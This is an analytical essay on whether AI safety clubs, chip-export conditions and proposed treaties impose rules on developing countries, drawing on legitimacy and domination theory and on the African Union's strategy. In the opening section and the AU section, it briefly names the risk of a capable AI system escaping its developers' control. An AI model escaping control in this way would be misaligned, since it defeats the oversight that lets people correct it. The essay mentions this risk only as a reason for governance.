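# Whether Safety Conditions on AI Market Access Are Regulatory Imperialism Toward Developing Countries

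## What a safety condition on market access is and when it could be called imperialism

A market access condition is a rule that a country or firm must meet a stated standard before it can sell into a market or buy from it. Governments have long set such conditions for food, medicines, chemicals and weapons. Some researchers and governments now want them for advanced artificial intelligence. States that met safety standards would trade AI models, or the chips that run them, with one another, and states that fell short would lose some or all of that trade. Critics object that rich countries would write the standards and poorer ones would have to accept them. They call this regulatory imperialism, meaning that a powerful state uses its market to impose its rules on weaker states that had no say in them.

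Conditions on market access can apply to imports or exports. An import-side condition governs what outsiders may sell into the rule-maker's market. For example, the European Union bans beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, so a rancher abroad may use the hormones only on animals whose meat won't go to Europe. An export-side condition governs what foreigners may buy. An American maker of military-grade night-vision goggles needs a government licence to sell them abroad, and the buyer usually has to promise not to pass them on without permission. A rancher who won't follow the European rule loses one market and can look for another, but a foreign buyer who can't get the goggles has to go without unless another country makes a pair as good.

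That difference matters more for AI than for beef. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, able to pose serious risks to public safety, and nearly all of them come from American and Chinese companies. Few developing countries (low- and middle-income states, often called the Global South) have such models to sell. An import-side rule on frontier models therefore affects them indirectly, for instance through a Nairobi firm that builds a product on another company's model and offers it in Europe. An export-side rule affects them directly, because they buy their models, chips and cloud services from abroad. An AI safety club, a group of states that share AI safety standards and give members trade or technology access that outsiders lack, would also affect them directly, especially if it admitted members by approving a state's whole regulatory system.

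Safety here mostly means protection from catastrophic risk, the chance of very large, possibly worldwide harm. Attackers might use AI to make a biological weapon or shut down power grids, or a capable system might escape its developers' control. Most existing AI law deals with familiar harms, such as biased hiring software and leaked personal data, which a country can largely address within its own borders. Much of the anger at European rules is about those that cover these familiar harms, and it does not automatically apply to rules on catastrophic risk.

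### The two positions

Critics first point out that trade in AI is already unequal. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe countries across Africa, Asia and Latin America that must adopt systems built elsewhere, on data about other people, and they call the result a contemporary form of technological colonialism. They cite figures showing that 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, and that Africa's rate is 37% against 67% worldwide. The places that build the technology also lead in writing its rules, and frameworks such as the EU's AI Act are spreading without most of the poorer countries taking part. A safety condition on trade could make both problems worse. A government that had no say in the standard would have to spend scarce money and assign scarce officials to meet it, or lose tools its economy had come to need.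 It would also become more technologically dependent, meaning more reliant on foreign models, chips or cloud services that suppliers or their governments can withdraw.

Defenders answer that the worst dangers cross borders. A model that can help a small group make a pathogen is dangerous wherever someone trains or runs it, so no government can protect its public by regulating only its own companies. A country with few hospitals and few network-security staff would be among the worst placed to cope, so the standard would protect its people too. Defenders also argue that no one has a right to sell in another country's shops, or to buy its chips, on terms of their own choosing. The EU has long defended its own rules in a similar way. Anu Bradford (2014) reports in *Exporting Standards* that the EU says it merely holds foreign and domestic firms in its market to the same norms, and that it acts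 alone on climate change, while treaty talks stall, to supply something the whole world needs.

Both sides can be right at once. A danger may well cross borders, and the rule against it may still suit its author best.

### The phrase and its users

The phrase "regulatory imperialism" predates the debate over AI and owes much to complaints from American business. In October 2007, the Wall Street Journal published an editorial against the EU titled "Regulatory Imperialism". Its examples, as Telos' *Normative Empire* lists them, were the Microsoft affair, a ban on chlorine-rinsed poultry, a law on chemicals and a plan to tax airlines as part of climate policy. Poor countries were already part of the argument. In 2005, Lawrence Kogan, a critic of European food and environmental rules whom Bradford quotes, wrote of "environmental cultural imperialism" and of people who would be unable to feed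 themselves as a result. In 2020, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a review of Bradford's later book which argued instead that the practice is an affront to democracy in the countries subject to it. Critics have since applied the phrase to the EU's forest rules.

The fullest recent statement of the imperialism charge is *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (January 2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology. ITIF defines regulatory imperialism as a pattern in which the EU uses the pull of its market and its global standing to "impose its rules beyond its borders", without much concern for their effects on other countries. It accepts that the EU has every right to regulate its own market. It objects to the pressure on foreign governments to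 pass similar laws when they had no part in shaping the originals. Its best example is data protection, where the European Commission alone decides whether a country's law is "essentially equivalent" to Europe's, and so whether data may flow there freely. Because the Commission is judging a whole legal system, this is a fair model for what an AI safety club might do.

The argument is weaker for AI. ITIF counts imitation as evidence of coercion, yet it also quotes an Indonesian deputy minister who rates two of the EU's digital laws among the best frameworks available. Copying can also benefit the country that does it. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) points out that EU laws are detailed and exist in many languages, so a country with limited administrative capacity can in effect outsource its rule-making to a better-funded agency. ITIF also reports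 that India and South Africa have chosen not to follow the AI Act, and remarks that conformity with the EU is no longer essential. If a government can decline that easily, it is hard to say that anyone imposed the Act on it.

Bradford, the Columbia law professor who introduced the idea of the Brussels Effect, accepts much of the critics' description but rejects the label of imperialism. The Brussels Effect is the spread of EU rules abroad because firms and governments want access to the EU market. A foreign manufacturer adapts to the strictest large market it sells in and, if making two versions of a product would cost more than making one, sells the European version everywhere. Having paid for the change, it has a reason to lobby its own government to impose the same rule on local rivals. This requires a rule-maker with a big market, capable regulators and a preference for strict rules.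 The rule must also target something that cannot move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital, and firms must find it impractical to split their production by market. The EU does not have to threaten anyone. On Bradford's account, EU officials mainly wanted to hold their single market together, and influence abroad was a by-product.

She denies an imperial motive, but she does not claim that the affected firms and governments comply willingly. She says they face "involuntary incentives", and she describes the EU's method as a soft coercion that goes against its trading partners' preferences. She leaves open whether the outcome is good for the world. She also distinguishes trade conditionality from the Brussels Effect and groups it with diplomacy and sanctions, as a way for the EU to persuade or coerce when market forces are not enough. An AI safety club that traded only with approved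 states would belong in that group. Its founders could hardly call their influence on foreign governments a by-product, since the club's purpose would be to change what those governments do.

The Brussels Effect may also not spread AI rules very far. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) argues that AI raises far more open-ended uncertainties than data privacy did and that the AI Act consists largely of procedures. He expects regulators around the world to borrow from one another, with the EU as one of several participants.

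The critics who have clearly made this charge about AI are think tanks. ITIF tells developing countries to reject wholesale adoption of EU-style AI rules. The Free Market Foundation's *The ‘Brussels Effect’ and imperialism of expediency* (2025) accuses the EU of a "bureaucratic imperialism" that harms Africa in particular, and counts AI rules as part of it. The Diplomat's *Digital Empires* (2023) mentions unnamed foreign critics of EU digital regulation who use the phrase. All of these complaints concern the EU's rules for its digital market, not proposals to withhold chips or models from states without safety laws. None of the critics speaks for a government. The African Union and the Indian government have published their own positions, and a think tank's wording isn't evidence of what either of them thinks.

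### Legitimacy and domination

Bradford's argument depends on motive. Philosophers who write about power between unequal parties focus more on how the stronger party can use its power and what the weaker party can do about it.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when an international body has the right to rule. A body has this right if it is justified in making rules and penalizing violations, and if those subject to the rules have reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. State consent is not sufficient, because a weak democracy joins the World Trade Organization (WTO) when staying out would seriously harm it, and Buchanan and Keohane call such participation "hardly voluntary". Nor can every state's consent be necessary, since that would give tyrannies a veto. They do presume a body illegitimate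 if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. It must also not persist in serious injustice, must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver much better, and must follow its own declared aims and procedures.

They also require that outsiders be able to learn what the body does, get public reasons for it, and contest the terms of its accountability, including whom it is accountable to. Their cautionary example is the World Bank, which has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

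Buchanan and Keohane developed their standard for multilateral bodies, so it must be extended somewhat to cover a rule that one state sets at its own border. The standard is probably harder to meet in that case, because a state that sets a unilateral AI rule is acting outside such bodies. Weak states are the majority in multilateral bodies, and Buchanan and Keohane think they generally have less to fear from powerful states inside those bodies than from the same states acting outside them.

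A second body of work concerns domination. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), holds that one party dominates another when it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does so. A slave whose master is kind is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), gives three conditions for domination: one party depends on the relationship, in that leaving would be costly; the other party has more power; and no effective, commonly known rules or procedures constrain how it uses that power. By either account, a government that can stop chip exports at a minister's discretion dominates the countries that rely on those chips, even in years when it blocks no exports.

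Pettit and Lovett disagree about a case that matters for AI. Suppose a safety club publishes a fixed standard, applies it to everyone and lets an independent panel hear appeals, but no African state helped to write it. For Lovett, most of the arbitrariness would be gone, because known rules constrain the club. Pettit would still see domination if the states under the standard had no control over it. Much of the argument about AI conditions depends on which of them is right. A rule-maker can fairly easily offer predictable treatment but may be very reluctant to share control.

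### Five tests

These accounts, together with the critics' complaints, yield five working tests for any particular rule.

1. Voice in making the rule. Affected states should have taken part while the content was still open, and should be able to contest or revise it later. A vote, a place in the drafting group or a right of appeal counts for much more than an invitation to comment on a finished text.

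2. Cost of refusing. This is what a state loses by saying no, given where else it could sell or buy. The United States challenged the hormone-beef ban at the WTO and won its core claims. The EU kept the ban and put up with American retaliation. Refusal was affordable for Washington; Bradford doubts that a small developing country would even use the same right to retaliate.

3. Fit with the risks the affected state faces or causes. A rule fits if it deals with a danger to that state's own people, or with one that its conduct creates for others. It fits badly if it makes a country with no frontier developer and hardly any advanced chips set up a regulator for training frontier models, while the harms its citizens actually meet go unattended.

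4. Burden and dependence. Somebody has to pay for the testing, the lawyers and the new officials, and ITIF's complaints about compliance costs belong under this heading. The test also covers what the rule does to technological dependence over time. Money, training or guaranteed access to models would count in a rule's favour.

5. Equal binding. The rule-maker should hold its own companies and agencies to the same standard, with the same enforcement. The hormone ban passes, since European farmers are under it too. A government that denied foreigners chips on safety grounds while leaving its own laboratories unregulated would fail. Identical wording is not always enough: ITIF observes that the EU's special duties for the largest digital platforms apply almost exclusively to firms from outside the EU.

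Two of the five tests, voice and the cost of refusing, show whether a rule is an imposition at all. If a state helped to write the rule, or can refuse it without much loss, the rule is not imperialism, even if it is clumsy. The other three tests, fit, burden and equal binding, bear on whether an imposition is defensible. Buchanan and Keohane treat their substantive criteria as matters of degree to be weighed together, so falling short on one need not be decisive, and the five tests work best in the same way. A government could be justified in acting against a grave and urgent danger without consultation if it bound itself first and carried most of the cost, but it would then owe the affected states a say in later decisions.

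The answers will differ among developing countries. India has a huge market and, as Okolo and Raji note, is building significant AI capabilities, so it can bargain or refuse. Kenya has a technology sector that wants European customers, and it passed a data protection law that borrowed heavily from the EU's, with the EU's active support. By ITIF's account, it has still not received the Commission's approval for free data flows, so it has borne the cost of complying without the full access that was supposed to follow. A small low-income state has almost nothing to sell at the frontier of AI and few officials to send to a drafting meeting. A condition on AI trade might do it little harm today, when most of its people are offline, but a great deal once its banks and clinics run on foreign models. Its signature on a safety standard would also be the hardest to interpret, since a government in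 no position to refuse will sign whether or not it agrees.

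## Proposals to trade AI only with certified states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early and unusually detailed plan for an AI safety club. Its twelve authors, most of them at British and American universities and research institutes and two at Microsoft, propose that governments create an International AI Organization to write minimum safety standards for civilian AI and judge which states meet them. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, the organization would assess a state's whole regulatory system instead of single firms or products, so even a careful company would fail if its country was not certified.

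The idea comes largely from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and airports. It cannot ban airlines from flying, but the American aviation regulator assesses foreign governments against ICAO standards and can bar all of a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short. China and the EU have related rules. The Financial Action Task Force similarly puts states with weak controls on money laundering on a "black" or "grey" list. Trager and colleagues draw on both bodies. Fifty-two governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in 1944, whereas the G7, a group of rich countries, set up the Task Force. An AI body could be founded either way, and the choice would matter a good deal to a state that wants a voice in the rules.

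### From certificate to trade ban

The leading AI states would begin by regulating their own companies and helping other governments set up similar regulatory agencies. The new organization would then examine each state's laws and its capacity to enforce them. A state with good laws but no staff to enforce them should fail certification.

Members would then close their markets to AI from uncertified states. The ban would also cover goods whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. Trager and colleagues word the test in more than one way. In one passage, every jurisdiction in the AI supply chain must have a certificate, but in a summary list, only the state where the AI was trained needs one. Suppose that the United States has a certificate and Kenya does not, and that a Nairobi firm adapts an American model and sells the result in Europe. The firm would lose its European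 customers under the first version of the test but keep them under the second.

The plan also gives members the option to withhold chips, models and other AI products from uncertified states, and to agree not to supply a buyer that another member has refused. A certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying these products, because existing chip restrictions also depend on other factors, often geopolitical ones. A developing country could therefore pay for full compliance and still not get the chips.

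Under the last element, the organization could refuse a certificate to any state that had not written the trade bans into its own law. Most international agreements are weak because punishing a violator also harms the state that does it, and each government would rather leave it to another. Here punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to act together to stop it. The paper acknowledges that such a strict version would be harder to launch, and that the departure of one key market might lead others to leave. It does not discuss the effect on a small state's regional trade. If Kenya joined and Uganda did not, for example, Kenya would have to bar Ugandan goods that contain AI from uncertified states, or lose its own certificate.

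The case for using trade in this way rests partly on experience. Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties which found that those with a trade or finance component were likelier to have their intended effects. They also report that 76% of countries complied with the Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, though they caution that its effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. These figures are decent evidence that market pressure changes what governments do. Critics of regulatory imperialism would not dispute that, since it is what they are complaining about. (The authors also argue that the bans could be lawful under world trade rules, a question that environmental import bans have already tested.)

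### What the thresholds would catch

Whether these proposals affect a developing country depends on the thresholds at which the rules apply. Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence that a certified state would have to require, and offer their numbers as examples. One covers the development and deployment of models that take more than about 10^24 FLOP to train. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total measures how much computing went into training.) Another covers companies that train models above some amount of computing. The third covers data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end AI chips. Their operators would have to account for every such chip they buy, defend against sophisticated hackers, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse to serve those without a licence.

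The smallest data centre that needs a licence, with 1,000 chips, could carry out the smallest licensed training run, of 10^24 operations, in about a month. A modern data-centre chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A thousand chips would then perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second and reach 10^24 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000, so 1,000 would cost roughly $31 million, before the building and the electricity. A middle-income country could buy that many for its universities and then need a frontier AI licence to run them.

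India is well past that size, with about 38,000 AI chips in a shared public pool by late 2025, according to its government. Private cloud companies own the chips and rent them out at subsidised rates from several sites, so they don't form a single machine. If they did, and all were as fast as the chips in the example, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 hours. Any provider with more than 1,000 of them in one data centre would need a licence.

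Proposals differ widely on how much training compute should trigger regulation. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023. The lowest threshold they found was 10^21 FLOP, suggested by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Tolga Bilge proposed 10^23, and the campaign group PauseAI proposed the highest, 10^25. The EU's AI Act presumes serious risk above 10^25. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. The table shows how long the same 1,000 chips would need to reach each threshold.

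| Training threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | 42 minutes |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues (monitoring begins) | 7 hours |
| 10^23 | Bilge | 3 days |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues (licence); Scher and colleagues (ban) | 29 days |
| 10^25 | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 9.5 months |
| 10^26 | US executive order of 2023 | 8 years |

With a threshold of 10^26 operations, the rules would not affect a modest national computing centre in practice, because reaching it would take the centre eight years and nobody would run a training job that long. A threshold of 10^24 would cover some of the centre's training runs, and at 10^21 even a student project that runs for an afternoon could violate a treaty.

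The threshold would also have to change over time. Trager and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP in 2023, and by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, that is a reason to raise the threshold. But better methods are a reason to lower it, since they have been cutting the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that rate, what takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. A regulator who wanted to hold danger constant would lower the threshold, and a computing centre in Nairobi or Dhaka could then come under the rules without buying any new chips. The power to revise the threshold therefore matters at least as much to a developing country as the initial threshold it agrees to.

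### What the plan offers developing states

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that everyone has a stake in AI governance but not everyone has meaningful representation in it, and that a regulator able to check frontier AI would be beyond the means of many smaller and poorer states. Their main answer is monitoring as a service. At a government's request, the international body would inspect that country's companies itself, and the government would supply only the legal penalties. The body could also lend experts and help build a national agency. This help might resemble that given in aviation. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan found serious problems, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses.

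The service would substantially cut the cost of compliance, but it would treat states unequally even if the standard were the same for everyone. States with leading AI companies would monitor those companies through their own agencies, partly to keep trade secrets from leaking to foreign inspectors. International staff would mostly visit companies in poorer states that couldn't afford an agency. Under the proposal, the international body would also audit every state's regulator, which limits the imbalance without removing it.

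The proposal would put non-frontier states on the governing board alongside frontier states, technical experts and civil society, and it suggests regional quotas for staff. It also raises the possibility of reserving seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, because powerful states may stay away from a body they cannot steer. The paper gives two descriptions of the core group that would manage the negotiations. In the executive summary, the group has representatives from frontier and non-frontier states. In the conclusion, it consists of "experts and frontier states", and everyone else provides input. Under the second version, an African government could comment on the standard but would not help write it. Both versions allow six months from a global summit to agree on the structure, which is very little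 time for a ministry with two or three people who follow AI.

Some good safety standards depend on knowledge that frontier AI companies keep secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend such a standard without giving the technical explanation for it, though they concede that this would be less persuasive. Withholding the explanation would also violate Buchanan and Keohane's requirement that outsiders get public reasons for a rule. Bangladesh, for example, could be asked to spend money on a safeguard whose purpose the United States would not explain.

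The authors add that the organization, or a separate body, should share safe AI technology and spread the benefits widely. They say much less about what members would receive and who would pay for it than about the trade bans.

Finally, they warn against starting with a club of a few like-minded countries. Such a club could be set up faster than a global one, and its members would trust one another with more information, but starting this way would undermine its legitimacy with other states and those states' compliance. Trager and colleagues nevertheless recommend that governments consider beginning with a small group and expanding. They note that having this as an outside option, a fallback if talks fail, might make a broad agreement easier to reach. But states holding out would know that the club could go ahead without them, which could look to governments in Nairobi or Jakarta like pressure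 to accept whatever terms are offered.

### Why a state might join and still lose

Trager and colleagues say that their structure benefits all states, including developing ones. A simple calculation, with invented numbers and arbitrary units, shows why a long list of members would not prove this.

For a hypothetical developing country, joining the club adds safety worth 10 and costs 30 in new officials, testing and lost projects. If it stays out, it loses trade worth 50.

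| What happens | Safety | Compliance cost | Lost trade | Aid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No club exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The state joins | +10 | −30 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| The state stays out | 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| The state joins and a fund pays 25 | +10 | −30 | 0 | +25 | +5 |

The state joins because it would lose 20 by joining and 50 by staying out, but it still ends up 20 worse off than if nobody had founded the club. If a fund covered 25 of its costs, it would end up 5 better off instead.

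The size of the trade penalty affects whether the state joins, but the state benefits only if safety and aid together are worth more than the cost of compliance. Raising the penalty from 50 to 500 would bring in more reluctant members without making any of them better off. Even at 50, this state would join if compliance cost it 59. A founder therefore cannot cite the membership list as proof of consent, since it shows only that staying out was expensive. A better indication would be whether states still wanted to join once a fund had covered most of their costs and the penalty for refusing was small.

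The table also overstates how much safety a state gains by joining. Most of the protection in such a club comes from frontier states restraining their own companies. A country with no frontier developer has little to restrain, so it adds little to anyone's safety by joining and gets most of the protection either way. Suppose it gets 9 of the 10 units of safety without joining. Joining still leaves it at −20, while staying out now leaves it at −41, which is 9 units of safety minus 50 of lost trade. It still joins, but it gives up 30 units for one extra unit of safety. Without the trade penalty, it would have stayed out and ended up at +9, with little effect on the rest of the world.

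Defenders reply that a country with no frontier developer today might host one later. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, worries about "compute havens", the AI equivalent of tax havens, where companies could train models out of reach of any regulator. If the club exempted small states, one of them might attract developers by promising not to regulate them. The risk is real, but it depends on large stocks of chips, so a state's duties could depend on how many it has. A state with few advanced chips would only have to promise not to host unlicensed training, and fuller duties would begin when its stock passed a set size. Trager and colleagues say that their scheme could work with many kinds of standard, so it ought to allow a lighter one for such states.

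The invented numbers are also based on the assumption that the danger is modest. Someone who thinks that advanced AI might kill a large part of humanity would value the protection at far more than 10. If it is worth 100, and 90 of that arrives whether or not the state joins, the state gains 70 by joining and 40 by staying out. Either way, it is better off than it would be without a club, and the remaining dispute is about who should pay. Much of the disagreement between defenders and critics is therefore about how much the protection is worth, which depends on the evidence of how exposed poorer countries are.

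The comparison with "no club" can also mislead, because the alternative may not be free trade. Belfield points out that American chip controls already affect buyers around the world and have bipartisan support. A scheme that sells chips to anyone who meets a published standard would benefit states that cannot buy them at all, but would only add an obligation for states that can already buy them freely.

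### Three later proposals

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would pressure states almost entirely through access to chips. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, participating countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safety rules. He models the agreement on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. It would need active support from only a few countries, since the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He expects other states to take part once it exists, "whether they initially agreed with it or not", because they will want the chips. He is probably right about the incentives, but securing participation this way is close to what critics mean by imperialism.

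The agreement is narrow, which counts in its favour. Belfield estimates that the chips in question are less than 1% of all high-end chips, and his preferred threshold for scrutinising models, 10^26 FLOP, is high enough to spare nearly every public computing centre in the developing world. A country that wanted modest numbers of chips for hospitals and universities should hardly be affected. Under his proposal, the agency would have to police the dangers of frontier AI and also spread its benefits through training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for public purposes. He cites French proposals from before the 2025 Paris summit for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries. These are more concrete than anything in the 2023 plan, but they were recommendations to the summit, not terms of the agreement.

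His enforcement tools raise a harder problem. Future chips might report their location, or need a signed electronic permission at regular intervals and slow down or shut off without it. This is attractive to a seller worried about smuggling, but it would be a clear case of technological dependence for the buyer, because a foreign party could switch off a national computing centre after the country had paid for it. Under Pettit's account of domination, it would hardly matter that the seller never used the switch. Lovett would ask whether known rules governed its use, and a published procedure with an independent appeal might satisfy him.

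Belfield acknowledges that critics could say the agreement, like its nuclear model, unfairly divides states that are allowed a dangerous capability from those that are not. His examples of buyers who might resent this are the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are rich, and he says little about poor ones. The divide looks wider alongside another of his proposals, a joint project in which the United States and its democratic allies would carry out the largest training runs. The allies he names are Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, none of which is a developing country.

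Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, go much further. They want to stop, possibly for decades, the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval, and every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

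These demands are heavy for a non-frontier state. India would have 120 days to list and consolidate nearly its whole public pool. If an Indian laboratory then wanted to train a medium-sized language model from scratch, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site, and either could refuse. Adapting existing models would be easier. Many laboratories in poorer countries take open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and train them on a local language or task. By a common rule of thumb, adapting a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 billion fragments of text takes about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is just below the point where monitoring begins, and larger projects would need permission.

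An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would control the agreement. Each country could veto the technical staff's decisions. The council could invite other states to join its debates and might admit some as members, most likely those with significant power or leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act faster and that the two countries will dominate any AI agreement anyway. Their forecast may be right, but about 190 governments would still have to accept limits on research and computing from a body in which they had no vote.

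Members would normally deny chips and chip-making equipment to states outside the agreement, and Scher and colleagues mention that members could also cut off rented computing and access to models. They also consider sanctions and, against a state that was actually building superintelligence, action to disrupt the project. States that joined could keep buying chips and using existing AI under supervision, and might receive security benefits and access to infrastructure. The council's members would pay the organization's regular budget, so a poor state would owe nothing towards it, but it would still have to pay to consolidate its own chips.

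The draft binds states more equally than the other two schemes do. The United States and China would give up the most, because they are training the models above the limit, and the authors openly say that the agreement would surrender America's lead. A poor country could not reasonably complain that the powerful had exempted themselves, but it could complain that it had too little say in the agreement. The strength of that complaint depends on whether one accepts the authors' view of the danger. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is enough to justify the agreement, and if a chance that high is realistic, most people would forgive a good deal of high-handedness. If it isn't, the draft would give two governments a veto over a large part of the world's computing without that justification.

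Scholefield and colleagues include their own treaty proposal in the review. States would regulate models above a computing threshold, require audits of the developers, and halt development when auditors find an unacceptable risk. Almost all of these obligations would fall on frontier companies, so the treaty would require little of most developing countries. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would run the system and set and revise the threshold. The review lists institutes in the United States, Britain, Japan, the EU, Canada, France and Singapore. Kenya also helped to found the international network of such institutes in 2024, and India announced its own institute in 2025, but most poor countries have none and would have no part in setting the threshold. The review mentions a suggestion for regional institutes to support them, which could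 be a cheap way to give a group of African states both expertise and a say in the threshold.

Of the incentives that researchers have proposed for getting states to sign, Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising. Benefit-sharing means giving states away from the frontier some of the technology or the resources to build it. In the earlier calculation, benefit-sharing is the fund and trade is the penalty, so only benefit-sharing leaves the state better off. Scholefield and colleagues do not compare the two in this way. They set global inequality aside because the safety proposals they review do not directly address it, though they acknowledge that it matters. That is a reasonable limit for a review, but it is less comforting that the field's proposals leave inequality out, because they would distribute burdens among rich and poor states whether or not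 anyone studied how.

### What exists in December 2026

No international body certifies countries' frontier AI rules, and no group of states makes trade in AI depend on such a certificate. The most important talks are between the United States and China, which nearly every proposal treats as indispensable.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). President Trump said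 that they had discussed superintelligence, but they did not define it specifically. The American treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

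These announcements don't make trade with other countries conditional on safety, so they impose nothing on developing countries yet. But the talks are bilateral, so if they produce a standard, two governments will have written its first draft. India, the African Union, the states of Latin America and Southeast Asia, and the EU are not taking part. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. China's foreign ministry maintains that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance. It repeated this when a reporter asked whether the new dialogue marked a change of policy, and defended the dialogue in the same answer (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026).

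*China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, while China proposed a global organization for AI cooperation. Trust is a looser criterion than safety, since a country could meet every technical standard and still not be trusted. In July, 29 states including Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan signed the agreement to found China's organization. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (闫, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese state website, calls this a profound shift in global technology governance. The number of signatories doesn't show how much influence the members other than China will have. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that delegates at the Shanghai conference where the states signed warned that a fragmented system could isolate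 emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich economies.

Fragmentation lets a state that dislikes a club's terms buy elsewhere. In the invented example, a state that stayed out lost 50. If Chinese suppliers could replace 35 of that, it would lose only 15 and would refuse to join. If the founders leave China out, as Belfield expects, developing countries therefore gain some bargaining power, at least over models, which are easier to replace than the best chips. Scher and colleagues and Scholefield and colleagues think safety requires a club that includes both the United States and China. Such a club would be much better at stopping dangerous projects, but a country that objected to its rules would have almost nobody else to buy from.

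## The African Union's strategy and the risks African governments put first

Most African states had little part in designing the clubs they would join under these proposals, but they have published a good deal about what they want from AI. The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, adopted a continental strategy in 2024. Officials from 52 of those states signed a declaration in Kigali in 2025, and more than a dozen governments have national strategies. Neither the AU's strategy nor the declaration discusses safety conditions on trade. How African governments would receive such conditions has to be inferred from the risks they rank highest and their attitudes to foreign technology and rules.

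### The risks in the African Union's strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is mainly a development plan. It runs from 2025 to 2030 and covers fifteen areas of action, including farming, health, schools, data centres and start-ups.

The AU sorts the main risks into four groups. The environmental risks are emissions, electronic waste and the fresh water that data centres use for cooling. The "system-level" risks are biased software and the misuse of personal data. The "structural" risks are lost jobs, a wider gap between men and women, unequal access to AI and threats to intellectual property. The risks to African values include disinformation, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. The AU does not list catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon or a system that escapes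 its developers' control.

In a later chapter on safety and security, the AU warns of cyberattacks, fraud, fake media that erode trust in government, and physical danger as generative AI enters power grids and military systems. It credits this list to a British government paper, so foreign thinking about safety already informs the AU's own. It also worries that military AI could wrongly predict a conflict and set off an arms race. The strategy mentions existential risk once, when it recommends that the AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, lead Africa's part in global debates on AI governance and on "future planetary and existential risks". The AU seems to regard such dangers as a matter for international talks rather than for its own programme.

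The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an AU body, had already gone further on one point. In 2021 it called on member states to keep AI under human control and wanted that requirement written into human rights principles. Researchers who fear losing control of advanced AI ask for much the same thing, though the Commission based its call on human rights.

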